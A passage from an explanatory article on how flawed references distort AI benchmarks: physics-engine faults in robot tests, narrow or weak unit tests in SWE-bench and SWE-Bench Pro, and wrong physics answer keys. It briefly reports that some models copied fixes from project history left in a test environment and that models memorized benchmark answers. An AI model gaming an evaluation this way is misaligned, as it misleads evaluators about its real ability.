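Wang and colleagues also tested six video models on five of the rigid-body experiments. Each model received the first frame and a written description and generated the rest of the video. The researchers tracked the object in the generated video and checked separately whether its motion followed the right kind of law and whether the constants in that law were correct. For example, an object that falls from rest should cover a distance proportional to the square of the time, and the constant should correspond to an acceleration of 9.81 m/s².

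The models often got the form of the motion roughly right but the numbers wrong. For the falling ball, the acceleration closest to the correct value was 1.84 m/s², from Seedance 2.0. The video that best followed the expected law had an acceleration of only 0.088 m/s². Two models produced pendulums that fitted a regular swing almost perfectly, but with periods of 1.90 and 1.93 seconds instead of the measured 1.06.

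Slow motion would cause this kind of error, because it reduces the acceleration without changing the form of the law. To explain Seedance 2.0's results, the slowdown would have to differ between objects, at 2.3 times for the falling ball, 3 times for the pendulum and 6 times for the sliding metal cube.

Engines and video models therefore fail in different places. Gravity is written into an engine, so a simulated ball falls correctly until it hits the floor, while a video model can get the fall wrong from the first frame. At impacts, however, a video model can be more accurate than an engine. In one video from Wan 2.2, the last ball of Newton's cradle left with 76% of the first ball's momentum, much closer to the real 93% than either engine. A benchmark that used Isaac Sim as its reference would have given this video a large error because it was more realistic than the reference. Six of the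 ten combinations of model and prompt, though, produced no valid cradle.

Some benchmarks use a physics engine to grade a model's predicted motion. For *WMEval*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) built nine scenes in Unity, a widely used game engine that they call a "high-fidelity ground-truth oracle". They send the same actions to Unity and to a video model and compare the results. In a billiards scene, the momentum and energy of the balls in two models' videos were off by 27% and 23%.

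Hu and colleagues checked their measuring tools by running Unity's own videos through them. The error for billiards was 4.9%, so the tracking software does not explain most of the models' error. In another scene, a ball should strike a beam and set off a row of dominoes. An AI judge found the full chain of events in 13 of 15 Unity videos and in 3 of 15 from Project Genie, Google's interactive world model, a difference too large for the judge's own mistakes to explain. But these checks cannot detect errors in Unity's physics, because Unity supplies both the videos and the values they are compared with.

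How much this matters depends on the size of the failure. If the dominoes never fall or a car that should drive off stays parked, the video is wrong whatever contact rule the engine uses. A 20% difference in a ball's momentum after a collision is harder to interpret, because GAUGE found larger errors when other engines simulated impacts. The benchmark's bottle of liquid needs the most caution, because the liquid's surface tilts and wobbles according to a stylised formula. Hu and colleagues present the formula as a repeatable reference, not a general fluid simulation, so a video model that reproduced real sloshing could lose marks.

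### Contact faults in robot benchmarks

In robot benchmarks, a policy acts in a scene simulated by a physics engine, and a script checks at the end whether the task is complete. A fault in the engine can therefore change the outcome of an *episode*, which is one attempt at the task.

*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case from RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots. A policy called LingBot-VA places a can in a basket and lets go. In one 4-millisecond step, the can's speed jumps from 0.2 to 22 m/s, although no part of the robot is touching it. The can flies out and the benchmark records a failure.

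Zhou and colleagues traced the fault to the way PhysX 5.3.1 measures the distance between two shapes. The calculation uses triangles and discards any with an area below about 1.7 cm² as too small to be reliable. Some of the triangles that arise when an object rests against a thin wall are smaller than this. The engine then calculates that the can is deep inside the basket's wall, typically by 21.5 mm, when there is a gap of about 15 mm between the pieces involved. PhysX pushes overlapping bodies apart within one step, so correcting a 21.5 mm overlap in a 4-millisecond step separates them at 5.4 m/s.

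MuJoCo, which spreads the correction over about 39 milliseconds, would have handled the same overlap more gently. When the can was placed at 300 positions inside the basket without a robot, PhysX threw it out in 91% of them and MuJoCo in 5%. The softness that made MuJoCo less accurate on the tossed cube is an advantage here.

#### Finding the affected episodes

The researchers' auditing tool, SimuGuard, records every physics step and looks for objects that speed up for no good reason:

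1. It picks out an object that has just touched something and whose velocity changes by at least 0.35 m/s in one step, about nine times what gravity could add. The object must also travel at least 4 cm soon afterwards.
2. It discards cases that a fall could explain, by comparing the object's speed with the speed it would gain by dropping the same height.
3. It discards cases where the robot pushed the object through something else, such as bread in a basket that the robot shoves.

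SimuGuard can then replay an episode exactly, using the same starting scene and motor commands. To test whether the fault decided the outcome, it repeats the episode but, for a fraction of a second around the event, prevents PhysX from separating the thrown object from its surroundings faster than 1 m/s. This limit changed no outcomes in 133 episodes without a fault.

People still need to review the flags. Five robotics engineers judged 37 of 40 flagged clips from the can task to be physically implausible, but on two other benchmarks, RoboLab and RoboDojo, fewer than a third of the flags they checked marked real faults.

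#### How often it happens and what it changes

Across all 50 RoboTwin tasks, 80 of LingBot-VA's 2,060 episodes (4%) contained a fault. Most of these were in five tasks that involve placing or stacking objects in thin-walled containers, where 40 of its 44 failures contained a fault. Benchmarks that run on MuJoCo had few faults, with 2 in 400 episodes of LIBERO and 5 in 300 of RoboCasa, and the objects moved much more slowly.

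The fault can change an outcome in either direction. In the replay, 21 of the 40 failures with a fault became successes. Ten of the 19 successes with a fault became failures, partly because a can that the engine throws out may land back in the basket. In total, 31 of the 260 episodes changed outcome, but the net gain was only 11 successes, which raised the success rate from 83.1% to 87.3%.

The replay is not a perfect reference either. After the can flies out, the recorded commands respond to a can that is no longer in the basket, but in the replay it is still there. Some replays may therefore fail for a reason that has nothing to do with the policy's skill. Zhou and colleagues also tried other ways of scoring, and compared LingBot-VA with a second policy, HyVLA:

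| Success rate on the five container tasks | LingBot-VA | HyVLA |
|---|---|---|
| As the benchmark reports it | 83.1% | 90.0% |
| Episodes with a fault replayed | 87.3% | 91.0% |
| Episodes with a fault left out | 98.0% | 95.6% |
| New episodes in a repaired engine | 98% | 94% |

HyVLA leads by 7 points as reported and by 4 in the replays, but trails when the affected episodes are left out, which assumes they were no harder than the rest. The last row shows the most direct test, in which the researchers lowered PhysX's cut-off for small triangles, as a later version of the engine does, and ran 100 new episodes per policy. The fault disappeared for LingBot-VA and occurred once for HyVLA. However, the 4-point gap is small enough to be chance, and HyVLA succeeded in 196 of 200 further episodes. The safest conclusion is that the two policies are about equally good on these tasks and that HyVLA's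 original lead came largely from the engine.

In a comparison of five policies, the released engine also ranked HyVLA first, while the repaired engine ranked the policies in the same order as tests on a real robot. But on RoboDojo, correcting for faults did not change the order of the eight models, whose success rates ranged from 1% to 40%.

The fault also affects which scenes the benchmark uses. RoboTwin first runs a scripted demonstration in each scene and skips the scene if the demonstration fails. On the can task it skipped 22 scenes, and 16 of those demonstrations contained the fault. When the separation speed was limited, 13 of the 16 succeeded. Readers couldn't tell from any policy's score that these scenes were missing.

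These findings also matter for proposals to train models with an engine's checks as the reward. *Agentic Game Development as a Verifiable Trajectory Data Engine* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that such checks are harder to game than scores based on appearance, because a plausible texture does not change the result of a collision test. That is true of textures, but PhysX's collision test reported contacts that did not exist, in a pattern that depends on the shape of the container.

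### Comparing simulated and real scores

Developers can also test several policies both in simulation and on a real robot, rather than examine the engine, and check whether the scores agree. They usually report two numbers. The *Pearson correlation* is 1 when the simulated and real success rates lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. The *mean maximum rank violation* measures how badly the simulation misorders the policies. For each policy, developers find the others that the simulation wrongly ranks above or below it, and take the largest difference in real success rate between it and any of them. They then average these differences over all the policies.

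Suppose three policies have real success rates of 80%, 70% and 30%, and simulated rates of 50%, 60% and 10%. The simulation reverses the order of the first two, whose real rates differ by 10 points. Those two policies each have a violation of 0.10 and the third has 0, so the mean is 0.067. The Pearson correlation is still 0.93, because the third policy is far below the others in both the real and simulated rates. A high correlation across policies of very different quality is therefore weak evidence that the simulation can separate two good ones.

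*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds a simulated copy of a real scene from a single video. Over seven tasks and five types of policy, success in simulation agreed closely with real success, with a mean correlation of 0.911 and a mean rank violation of 0.018. An earlier system, PolaRiS, had a correlation more than 0.59 lower on the same policies without extra training on its simulated images.

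A learned video model can also serve as the simulator, in place of a physics engine. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a video world model trained on recordings of real robots to generate what the policy's cameras would see after each action. The resulting scores for eight policies correlated at 0.989 with a leaderboard of real trials.

The two tests measure different things, so this result does not necessarily conflict with GAUGE, where video models got even a falling ball wrong. Many robot policies fail because they reach for the wrong object, and a video can show that without precise physics. RoboWorld's scores also average over 4,186 generated episodes, and errors that affect all policies equally do not change their ranking.

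Jeon and colleagues also changed the scoring to reduce the effect of video errors. If an object vanishes while the robot is carrying it, a pass-or-fail judge would count that as the policy's failure. Their AI judge instead checks for such errors in the wrist camera's view, where most of them appear, and uses the fixed cameras to award 0 to 5 points for the progress made before the error.

Simulated success rates can be wrong even when they correlate highly with real ones. Suppose three policies succeed in 40%, 70% and 100% of real trials but in 0%, 32% and 64% of simulated ones. The correlation is 1 and there are no rank violations, but every simulated rate is 36 to 40 percentage points too low. Someone who saw only the simulated rates would conclude that the first policy never works.

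SimFoundry's own results include a smaller offset in the other direction. Ranawaka and colleagues tested one policy before and after two kinds of additional training on simulated data:

| Success rate on the trained tasks | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 30% | 28% |
| Trained from the general version | 51% | 45% |
| Trained from the robot-specific version | 61% | 46% |

The correlation over these three rows is 0.96. But the simulation overstates the last policy's score by 15 points and the original's by only 2, and it shows a 10-point gap between the two trained policies when the real gap is 1 point. The same system generated the trained policies' data and tested them, so they may share some of its errors, as weather models may when they are scored on the analysis they were trained on.

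### Correcting simulated scores with a few real trials

If the aim is to find a policy's real success rate, a few real trials can correct the simulation. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with *prediction-powered inference*, a statistical method that combines many cheap predictions with a few trustworthy measurements. (Researchers use the same idea to correct the scores of AI judges.)

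The method needs some paired trials, in which the policy attempts the same task with the same object both in reality and in simulation. The estimate is

real success ≈ average over all simulated trials + average of (real − simulated) over the paired trials

Suppose the policy succeeds in 70% of several hundred simulated trials. In the paired trials, it succeeds in 60% of the real attempts and 75% of the simulated ones. The simulation is therefore 15 points too generous, and the estimate is

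0.70 + (0.60 − 0.75) = 0.55

The real trials alone would have given 0.60. The corrected estimate is lower because the paired trials were slightly easier than average, as their simulated score of 0.75 shows. A constant offset in the simulator cancels out, however large it is.

The uncertainty depends on how much the difference between real and simulated results varies from one trial to the next. If there are *n* paired trials and *N* further simulated ones, the variance of the estimate is roughly

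Var(real − simulated)/*n* + Var(simulated)/*N*

Running more simulations shrinks only the second term. With real trials alone, the variance would be Var(real)/*n*, so the method helps only if the differences between real and simulated results vary less than the real results do. When real and simulated results have the same variance, their correlation must be above 0.5.

Each point in this correlation is a single object or starting position for one policy, whereas each point in the previous section's correlation was a policy's average over many trials. A simulator can rank policies almost perfectly and still fail to predict which objects a given policy will drop.

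Badithela and colleagues tested the method with a robot arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They trained one policy only to put a tomato on a plate, then tested it on the other objects. To make the simulated results less erratic, they averaged the results from 20 slightly different simulated starts for every real one. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. With 60 paired objects and 700 additional simulated ones, the 90% confidence interval was 0.16 wide on average, compared with 0.187 for the real trials alone. The method saved over 25% of the real trials needed to get an interval that narrow without simulation.

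For a second policy, π₀, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was just over 20%. Simulated trials beyond about 500 didn't help, because the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 pairs.

The method gained nothing when the researchers left out the most difficult of π₀'s four starting positions. From the other three, π₀ did well with most objects, and the simulator could not predict the small differences that remained. The correlation between real and simulated results fell to about −0.05, and the differences between them varied more than the real results did, so adding simulated trials could not narrow the interval.

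The guarantee for these intervals assumes that the paired and additional trials come from the same population. Badithela and colleagues could only approximate this, by taking their additional objects from a public library of 3D models and removing types that had no counterpart among the real objects. If the remaining models were still harder to grasp than the real objects, the first term of the estimate would be too low and the paired trials would not correct it.

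## Code graded by unit tests

The usual reference for software is a set of *unit tests*, short programs that each run one part of the code and check the result. These tests run quickly and don't need a human or AI judge. But no set of tests can cover everything a program should do, and many benchmarks take their tests from existing projects, whose developers wrote them for a different purpose.

### How SWE-bench grades a change

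SWE-bench, released in 2023, is the best-known benchmark of this kind. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. Each began as an *issue*, a bug report or request, which a developer resolved with a *pull request*, a proposed change to the code that usually comes with new tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the grading:

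1. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix. It does not see the tests.
2. It writes a *patch*, a set of edits to the code.
3. The grader applies the patch and runs the tests that failed before the developer's fix and passed after it.
4. It also runs regression tests, which passed both before and after the fix, to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

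The patch must pass every test.

The tests in step 3 are known only to distinguish the broken program from the developer's repaired version. Many other programs would also resolve the issue, and many more would almost resolve it. Developers write these tests to confirm that their own fix works, so the tests can rely on its function names, error messages and formatting, and a different correct fix may fail them. A wrong fix may also pass if it fails only in a case the developer had no reason to test.

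*SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harder it is to distinguish all the right patches from the wrong ones. It evaluated AI-written tests on 619 tasks with 82,579 patches from coding agents. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best main setup produced tests that failed before the reference fix and passed after it on 59.3% of tasks. The tests also judged every sampled patch correctly on only 9.2% of tasks. Correctness was determined by the source benchmarks' own tests, so the figures include those tests' errors.

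### Narrow and wide tests

In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove the unfair tasks from SWE-bench. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026, progress on this set had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI therefore investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or from flawed tasks.

OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved over 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they flagged. The reviewers found material faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, *narrow tests* required implementation details that a correct patch doesn't need. In 18.8%, *wide tests* checked for behaviour that the task description didn't mention. The other 5.1% had other kinds of faults.

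A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, has a narrow test. The task is to make pylint's diagram generator read type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds. The developer's fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports it by that name. The name doesn't appear in the issue describing the task, and a fix doesn't need a separate function. Without a function of that name, the test file stops with an import error before checking any diagrams.

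The tests for one task from sympy, a mathematics library, check more than the issue describes. The function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers *x* whose *n*th power leaves the same remainder as *a* when divided by *p*. According to the issue, the function misses the solution *x* = 0 when *p* divides *a* exactly. But the developer's pull request also fixed two other issues, and its tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the missing zero correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

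The 59.4% amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. The rate does not apply to the other 362 tasks, because OpenAI audited only tasks that a model often failed. If no one could pass those 82 tasks from the description alone, a perfect programmer would score at most 83.6%, which is less than three points above the best published score.

### Passing an impossible test

A model can pass a narrow test if it has already learned the developer's fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks, from the web framework Django, require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that such a parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". Django did add it in version 4.1, and OpenAI concludes that the model had learned the contents of the release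 notes.

These passes are more informative than passes on fair tasks, which a model can achieve through either skill or memory. Skill at resolving the issue does not help a model find an arbitrary name that the issue leaves out, so a pass suggests that the model had information about the reference itself. Like the document classifier that scored above the ceiling set by its wrong labels, the model has matched the reference where the reference is faulty.

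The model might have got the right answer in other ways:

- It could have guessed. OpenAI grants that some models might think of `get_annotation`, and nearby code can suggest a name. It doesn't give the number of near-impossible tasks, but if they were the 82 faulty ones, guessing would have had to succeed 38% of the time to produce 31 passes. That seems too high for arbitrary names, but not for tasks that the reviewers judged too harshly.
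- It could have looked up the fix. On SWE-Bench Pro, a later benchmark, the test environment contained each project's later history, including the fix. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*, some models copied it from there.
- The grader could have misread the results. *UTBoost* (2025) found that the program that reads SWE-bench's test logs had missed many tests, and that 79 wrong patches had passed on Verified as a result.

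The `edit_only` transcript makes memory the best explanation for that task. But the model may have learned the parameter from Django's public release notes, as a human programmer could, without having seen the benchmark's answer.

OpenAI also looked for direct evidence that models had memorized the tasks. It gave GPT-5 the fix and the tests for each task, and up to 15 turns to draw details out of another model. A separate AI model checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix from little more than the task's identifier. OpenAI chose these as strong examples and does not give an overall rate.

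*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) reports how often models had signs of prior knowledge of the tasks. Human experts revealed each issue piece by piece to a model that had no access to the code, and judged whether its answers reflected prior knowledge. Every model tested showed clear signs of it on more than 65% of the Verified tasks, and recalled the patch or the tests on more than 18%. These rates don't measure how much memory raised the models' scores, since a model might have solved those tasks without it.

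Models have recalled hidden requirements from newer benchmarks too. *Terminal-Bench 4.0* includes a task whose hidden tests use four vocal ranges that the instructions leave out. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that a model stated all four.

Narrow tests can change the ranking of models as well as lower their scores. They reject most correct patches from a model that works only from the description, but fewer from a model that has memorized the fix. Because the false negative rate differs between models, a model that has memorized more fixes can rank above one that is better at programming.

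### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark that also takes its tasks from the history of real projects. When Scale AI launched *SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT-5 led the leaderboard with 23.3%, while most top models scored over 70% on Verified. Eight months later, the best score on Pro's 731 public tasks was 80.3%.

In July 2026, five months after recommending the benchmark, OpenAI published an audit of it, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then ran the tests for each flagged task and investigated failed attempts in the project's code, several times per task, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged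 task, forming their own view from the description, tests and reference fix before they saw the filter's analysis.

| | Agents and a researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Share of all 731 tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Share with tests that check too little | 4.1% | 9.4% |

The faults included strict tests and unstated requirements, which the earlier audit called narrow and wide tests. Some descriptions were also misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the OpenLibrary project, where the description specifies one space but the hidden test requires two.

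The two reviews differed most on *low-coverage tests*, which check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete patch can pass. The engineers found more than twice as many as the other review did. One likely reason is that an overly strict test produces error messages that an agent can investigate, while a low-coverage test produces only a pass, so a reviewer has to notice what it doesn't check. The initial filter also relied partly on failed attempts, and neither review covered the 445 tasks it didn't flag. Both counts are therefore probably too low, especially for low-coverage tests.

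The best score suggests that models were passing some of the broken tasks. Tasks with low-coverage tests don't lower the ceiling, because a correct patch can still pass. Excluding them, and counting each task under its main fault, leaves about 170 broken tasks by the agents' count and 180 by the engineers'. A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, so even a model that solved every other task must have passed at least 26 of the broken ones by the first count, or 36 by the second. Some of these may have been just difficult, or open to a lucky guess. On Verified, the best score was still below the ceiling, so the problem could be found only by looking at individual tasks.

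Datacurve, a startup that released the rival benchmark DeepSWE, estimated both kinds of error. It ran ten model setups on 30 random SWE-Bench Pro tasks, three times each, and had an AI judge check the patches. VentureBeat reports that the tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, and that about a third of all verdicts were wrong. The third figure is consistent with the first two only if they are shares of all the attempts, in which case *J* is at most 0.39, whatever the models' true success rate. If they are instead the false positive and false negative rates, *J* is about 0.68. The judge's errors add more uncertainty.

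*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks, far more than OpenAI had found broken in either of its reviews. It also stops models from looking up the fix during a test, though they may still have memorized it. The best systems now solve almost every task, so faulty tests may have caused many of the earlier failures, although the models have also improved.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI did not publish its labels for individual tasks in either audit. Outsiders therefore can't exclude the tasks that OpenAI judged broken and rescore the old results.

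### Wrong patches that pass

The 2024 screening of SWE-bench looked for tests that reject valid patches. *RoboBugBench* (2026) notes that the screening did not measure how often the tests accept wrong patches. Later work has measured this by applying stricter checks to patches that had already passed.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to strengthen the tests for Verified. The model first wrote tests for relevant code that the existing tests never ran. It then wrote deliberately faulty patches that still passed, and added tests to catch them. The 30 leading agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%). The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. Scores fell by a similar amount on a sample of SWE-Bench Pro tasks, so the tests for these harder tasks were no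 better.

One task asks for a change in how Django passes a database password to another program. That program accepts only text, so the developer's fix converts the password to text first. The original test used a password that was already text, so twenty-five patches passed without the conversion, but they would fail if a user set the password as a number.

Stricter tests can also be unfair. Yu and colleagues checked their tests for all 500 tasks and found 53 tasks whose tests depended on details of the reference fix. They corrected these tests before calculating the 19.8%. Leaving out the 53 tasks still gives 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2%. They describe all the rejected patches as incorrect, but examined only 100 by hand, to classify the errors. Most of those 100 had faulty logic or missed edge cases.

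The measured error rate depends heavily on the check. On the same 11,041 patches, the extra tests from *UTBoost* rejected only 105. An audit called PatchDiff, which Wu and colleagues summarise, ran all the developers' available tests on 877 passing patches from three systems, and 68 failed. PatchDiff also generated inputs on which a patch and the reference fix might behave differently, and flagged 260 patches. Reviewers examined 77 of these and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They could not judge the other 51, because a difference from the reference does not show which behaviour the issue requires.

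For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three projects to review 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. The maintainers also reviewed 47 original human fixes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. After adjusting for this, METR found that the maintainers would still reject roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human developers, had no chance to respond to comments.

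The maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't resolve the issue or broke other code, and others for poor style or for not following the project's standards, so half is not the tests' false positive rate. Patches rejected for style or standards are correct if the truth is whether the program works, but not if it is whether a project would use the patch. Unit tests measure little of what a project requires beyond working code.

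METR found few false negatives. The maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. Differences between the studies explain some of the apparent conflict with OpenAI's audit. OpenAI selected tasks that a strong model often failed, and METR's three projects do not include sympy or Django. METR's maintainers were also deciding whether to merge each patch, so they could reject one that worked but was badly written.

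## Physics answers graded against answer keys

A software task can have many correct solutions, but a well-posed physics question usually has one final answer, which a benchmark can store in a key. The grader may still reject a correct answer if the key is wrong, the question omits necessary information, or the answer is in a different form from the key.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how often each of these happens on six benchmarks. The study started from the conflict between leading models' poor scores on physics benchmarks and the strong results reported by physicists who used them at work. Three of the benchmarks, PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics, draw mainly on existing exercises and exams. Experts wrote new questions for the other three: CMT-Benchmark, on the theory of solids and liquids; CritPt, on research-level problems;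 and HLE-Physics, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI presented that exam, which has 2,500 questions across many subjects, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

### Sorting the failures

The auditors were physics faculty and graduate researchers, nearly all from Yale, who reviewed questions in their own subfields. They assigned each case to one of three categories:

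- *Benchmark error*: the question or its key is faulty.
- *Grader error*: the question and key are sound and the model's answer is correct, but the grader rejected it.
- *Model error*: the question and key are sound and the model's answer is wrong.

On four of the benchmarks, the auditors reviewed only questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt in a separate run. The model had up to five attempts per question on HLE-Physics and PHYBench and one on the other two benchmarks. This left 250 questions for physics PhD students to review. On CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, specialists reviewed every question they took on, whether or not a model had passed it.

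| Cases | Benchmark error | Grader error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | unknown | 2 |
| CritPt | 21 | unknown | 5 |

On the three benchmarks from public sources, the auditors attributed 148 of 152 cases to the benchmark or the grader. The model's physics may still have been wrong in some of those 148, because a faulty question counts as a benchmark error even if the model also made a mistake on it.

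The categories also involve judgment. Two students independently reviewed 196 of the 250 questions and chose the same category for 71% of them. A third reviewer settled the disagreements. The students could see the model's answer and an AI-written preliminary review, which may have influenced them.

Some failures were clearly the model's mistakes. One HLE-Physics question asks for the sum of three numbers called symmetry factors. In all four scored attempts, GPT-5.6-Sol correctly found 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals instead of the numbers themselves.

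### A correct answer in another form

A PHYBench question describes three identical balls that touch each other on a smooth table, with a rope around them at the height of their centres. A fourth identical ball, of weight *P*, rests on top. The task is to find the tension *T* in the rope.

The centres of the four balls form a regular tetrahedron. Without friction, the top ball pushes on each lower ball with a force of *P*/√6, whose horizontal part is *P*/(3√2). The rope pulls each lower ball inwards with a force of √3 × *T*. Setting the two horizontal forces equal gives *T* = *P*/(3√6), which was GPT-5.6-Sol's answer.

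The key has *T* = √6*P*/18, which is the model's answer with its top and bottom multiplied by √6. PHYBench's grader gave the model's answer zero because it compares how expressions are written, by measuring how many edits would turn one into the other. Both expressions equal about 0.136*P*, so substituting a number for *P* in each would have shown that they match.

The false negative rate of such a grader can differ between models because it depends on how a model writes its answers. On the original PHYBench, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 26.5%, 20 points behind Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. After the audit, with an AI judge comparing the answers, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 90.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89.9%. Ansari and colleagues had also dropped 13 faulty questions out of 100, but that cannot account for a 20-point gap.

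### Faulty questions and keys

CritPt's challenge 44 is to find the lowest energy, to three decimal places, of the Kitaev honeycomb model, which describes interacting quantum spins on a honeycomb grid. The question sets the strength of the interactions to 1 but doesn't include the energy formula. Physicists write the spins either as Pauli matrices, whose measured values are +1 and −1, or as spin operators, which are half as large. Each interaction multiplies two spins, so the lowest energy of a single interacting pair is −1 in the first convention and −1/4 in the second. A learned model could therefore calculate correctly and still differ from the answer key by a factor of four. The auditor repaired the question by adding the formula with Pauli matrices, which leaves the physics as hard as before.

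Some keys contain errors that a simple check would catch. One HLE-Physics problem is to find the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where each θ is the angle between two stars as an observer sees them. A cosine is never greater than 1, so the ratio can't be negative, but the key is −√2. The correct answer, which GPT-5.6-Sol gave, is 2 − √2.

PRISM-Physics includes a multiple-choice question about how long an electron takes to reach a detector, but the question gives no distance or speed. The answer key lists 33 nanoseconds. GPT-5.6-Sol replied that the time could not be determined and got no credit. A model could match this key only by guessing or by having seen the original source. Hidden function names in software tests create a similar problem.

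### How much of the rise comes from dropping questions

Ansari and colleagues then tested the models again. They repaired faulty questions in CMT-Benchmark and CritPt where they could, but dropped them from the other four benchmarks, so the scores before and after on those four are for different sets of questions. Multiplying each score by the number of questions gives the average number GPT-5.6-Sol got right per attempt.

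| GPT-5.6-Sol | Questions | Score | Right answers per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5% → 90.2% | 26.5 → 78.5 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0% → 94.6% | 13 → 70 |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0% → 92.1% | 83 → 75.5 |
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% | 95.5 → 91.3 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% → 87.2% | 30.5 → 42.8 |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% → 87.5% | 22.6 → 47.3 |

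On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, most of the rise in the model's score comes from better grading. It would still have scored 78.5% on PHYBench if every dropped question had counted as a failure.

On HLE-Physics, the number of right answers fell slightly, so the score rose only because there were fewer questions. This correction is fair if all 86 dropped questions were faulty, because no model should lose marks on faulty questions. The new score therefore depends heavily on the auditors' decisions. In 13 cases, one reviewer blamed the benchmark and another blamed the model. If all 13 questions were sound and the model got them wrong, its score would be about 71%.

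In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely examined 99 physics questions from the same exam and found fewer faults. They chose text-only questions that required an exact answer and several steps of reasoning, whether or not models had failed them. The key was wrong or unphysical for 16 questions. They also dropped 11 questions, mostly because these were ill-posed or had more than one defensible answer. About a quarter of the questions were therefore faulty, compared with at least 43% in the audit by Ansari and colleagues. The two sets of questions differ, so both figures could be right. But if only a quarter of the 202 questions were faulty and the model had failed all the restored ones, its score would be about 60%.

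Dropping questions also favours GPT-5.6-Sol over other models, because its failures determined which questions the auditors checked. A faulty question that it passed stayed in the exam and could still count against the others. On HLE-Physics, its lead over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 grew from 0.3 to 3 points. On CMT-Benchmark, where experts reviewed every question, its lead shrank from 7.5 to 2 points.

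CMT-Benchmark gives the cleanest comparison because the grader stayed the same and only one question was dropped. The model gained about 12 right answers out of 50, but some of the repairs may have made questions easier by stating an assumption the model would otherwise have had to work out.

The CritPt result is harder to interpret because the test conditions also changed. The original score comes from Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark*, which reports tests run without an agent harness (the software that lets a model use tools) and graded on the benchmark makers' server. The official answers are secret, so Ansari and colleagues' specialists derived their own. The team also let GPT-5.6-Sol use tools and covered only 56 of the 70 challenges. Under these conditions, the model scored 82.6% before any repairs, and the repairs added only about 5 points.

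Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to differences in evaluation. Tools can't explain all of it, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had none and still rose from 17.7% to 54.6%. The 16 challenges left out of the final set can't explain all of it either, because GPT-5.6-Sol would have scored 67.5%, twice its original score, even if it had failed every one of them. But without the official answers, outsiders can't tell how much of the gap comes from wrong keys, the grading server or the way the models were run.

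### Auditing the passes as well

Reviewing only the failures saves expert time, but it can find only errors that lowered the score. Suppose a grader marks 600 of 1,000 answers right and 400 wrong. An audit of the 400 finds that a quarter were correct, which adds 100 right answers and raises the score from 60% to 70%. If a tenth of the 600 accepted answers were wrong, the true number of right answers would be

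600 − 60 + 100 = 640

The true score is then 64%, so the one-sided audit more than doubled the correction, from 4 points to 10.

An audit of both sides avoids this bias:

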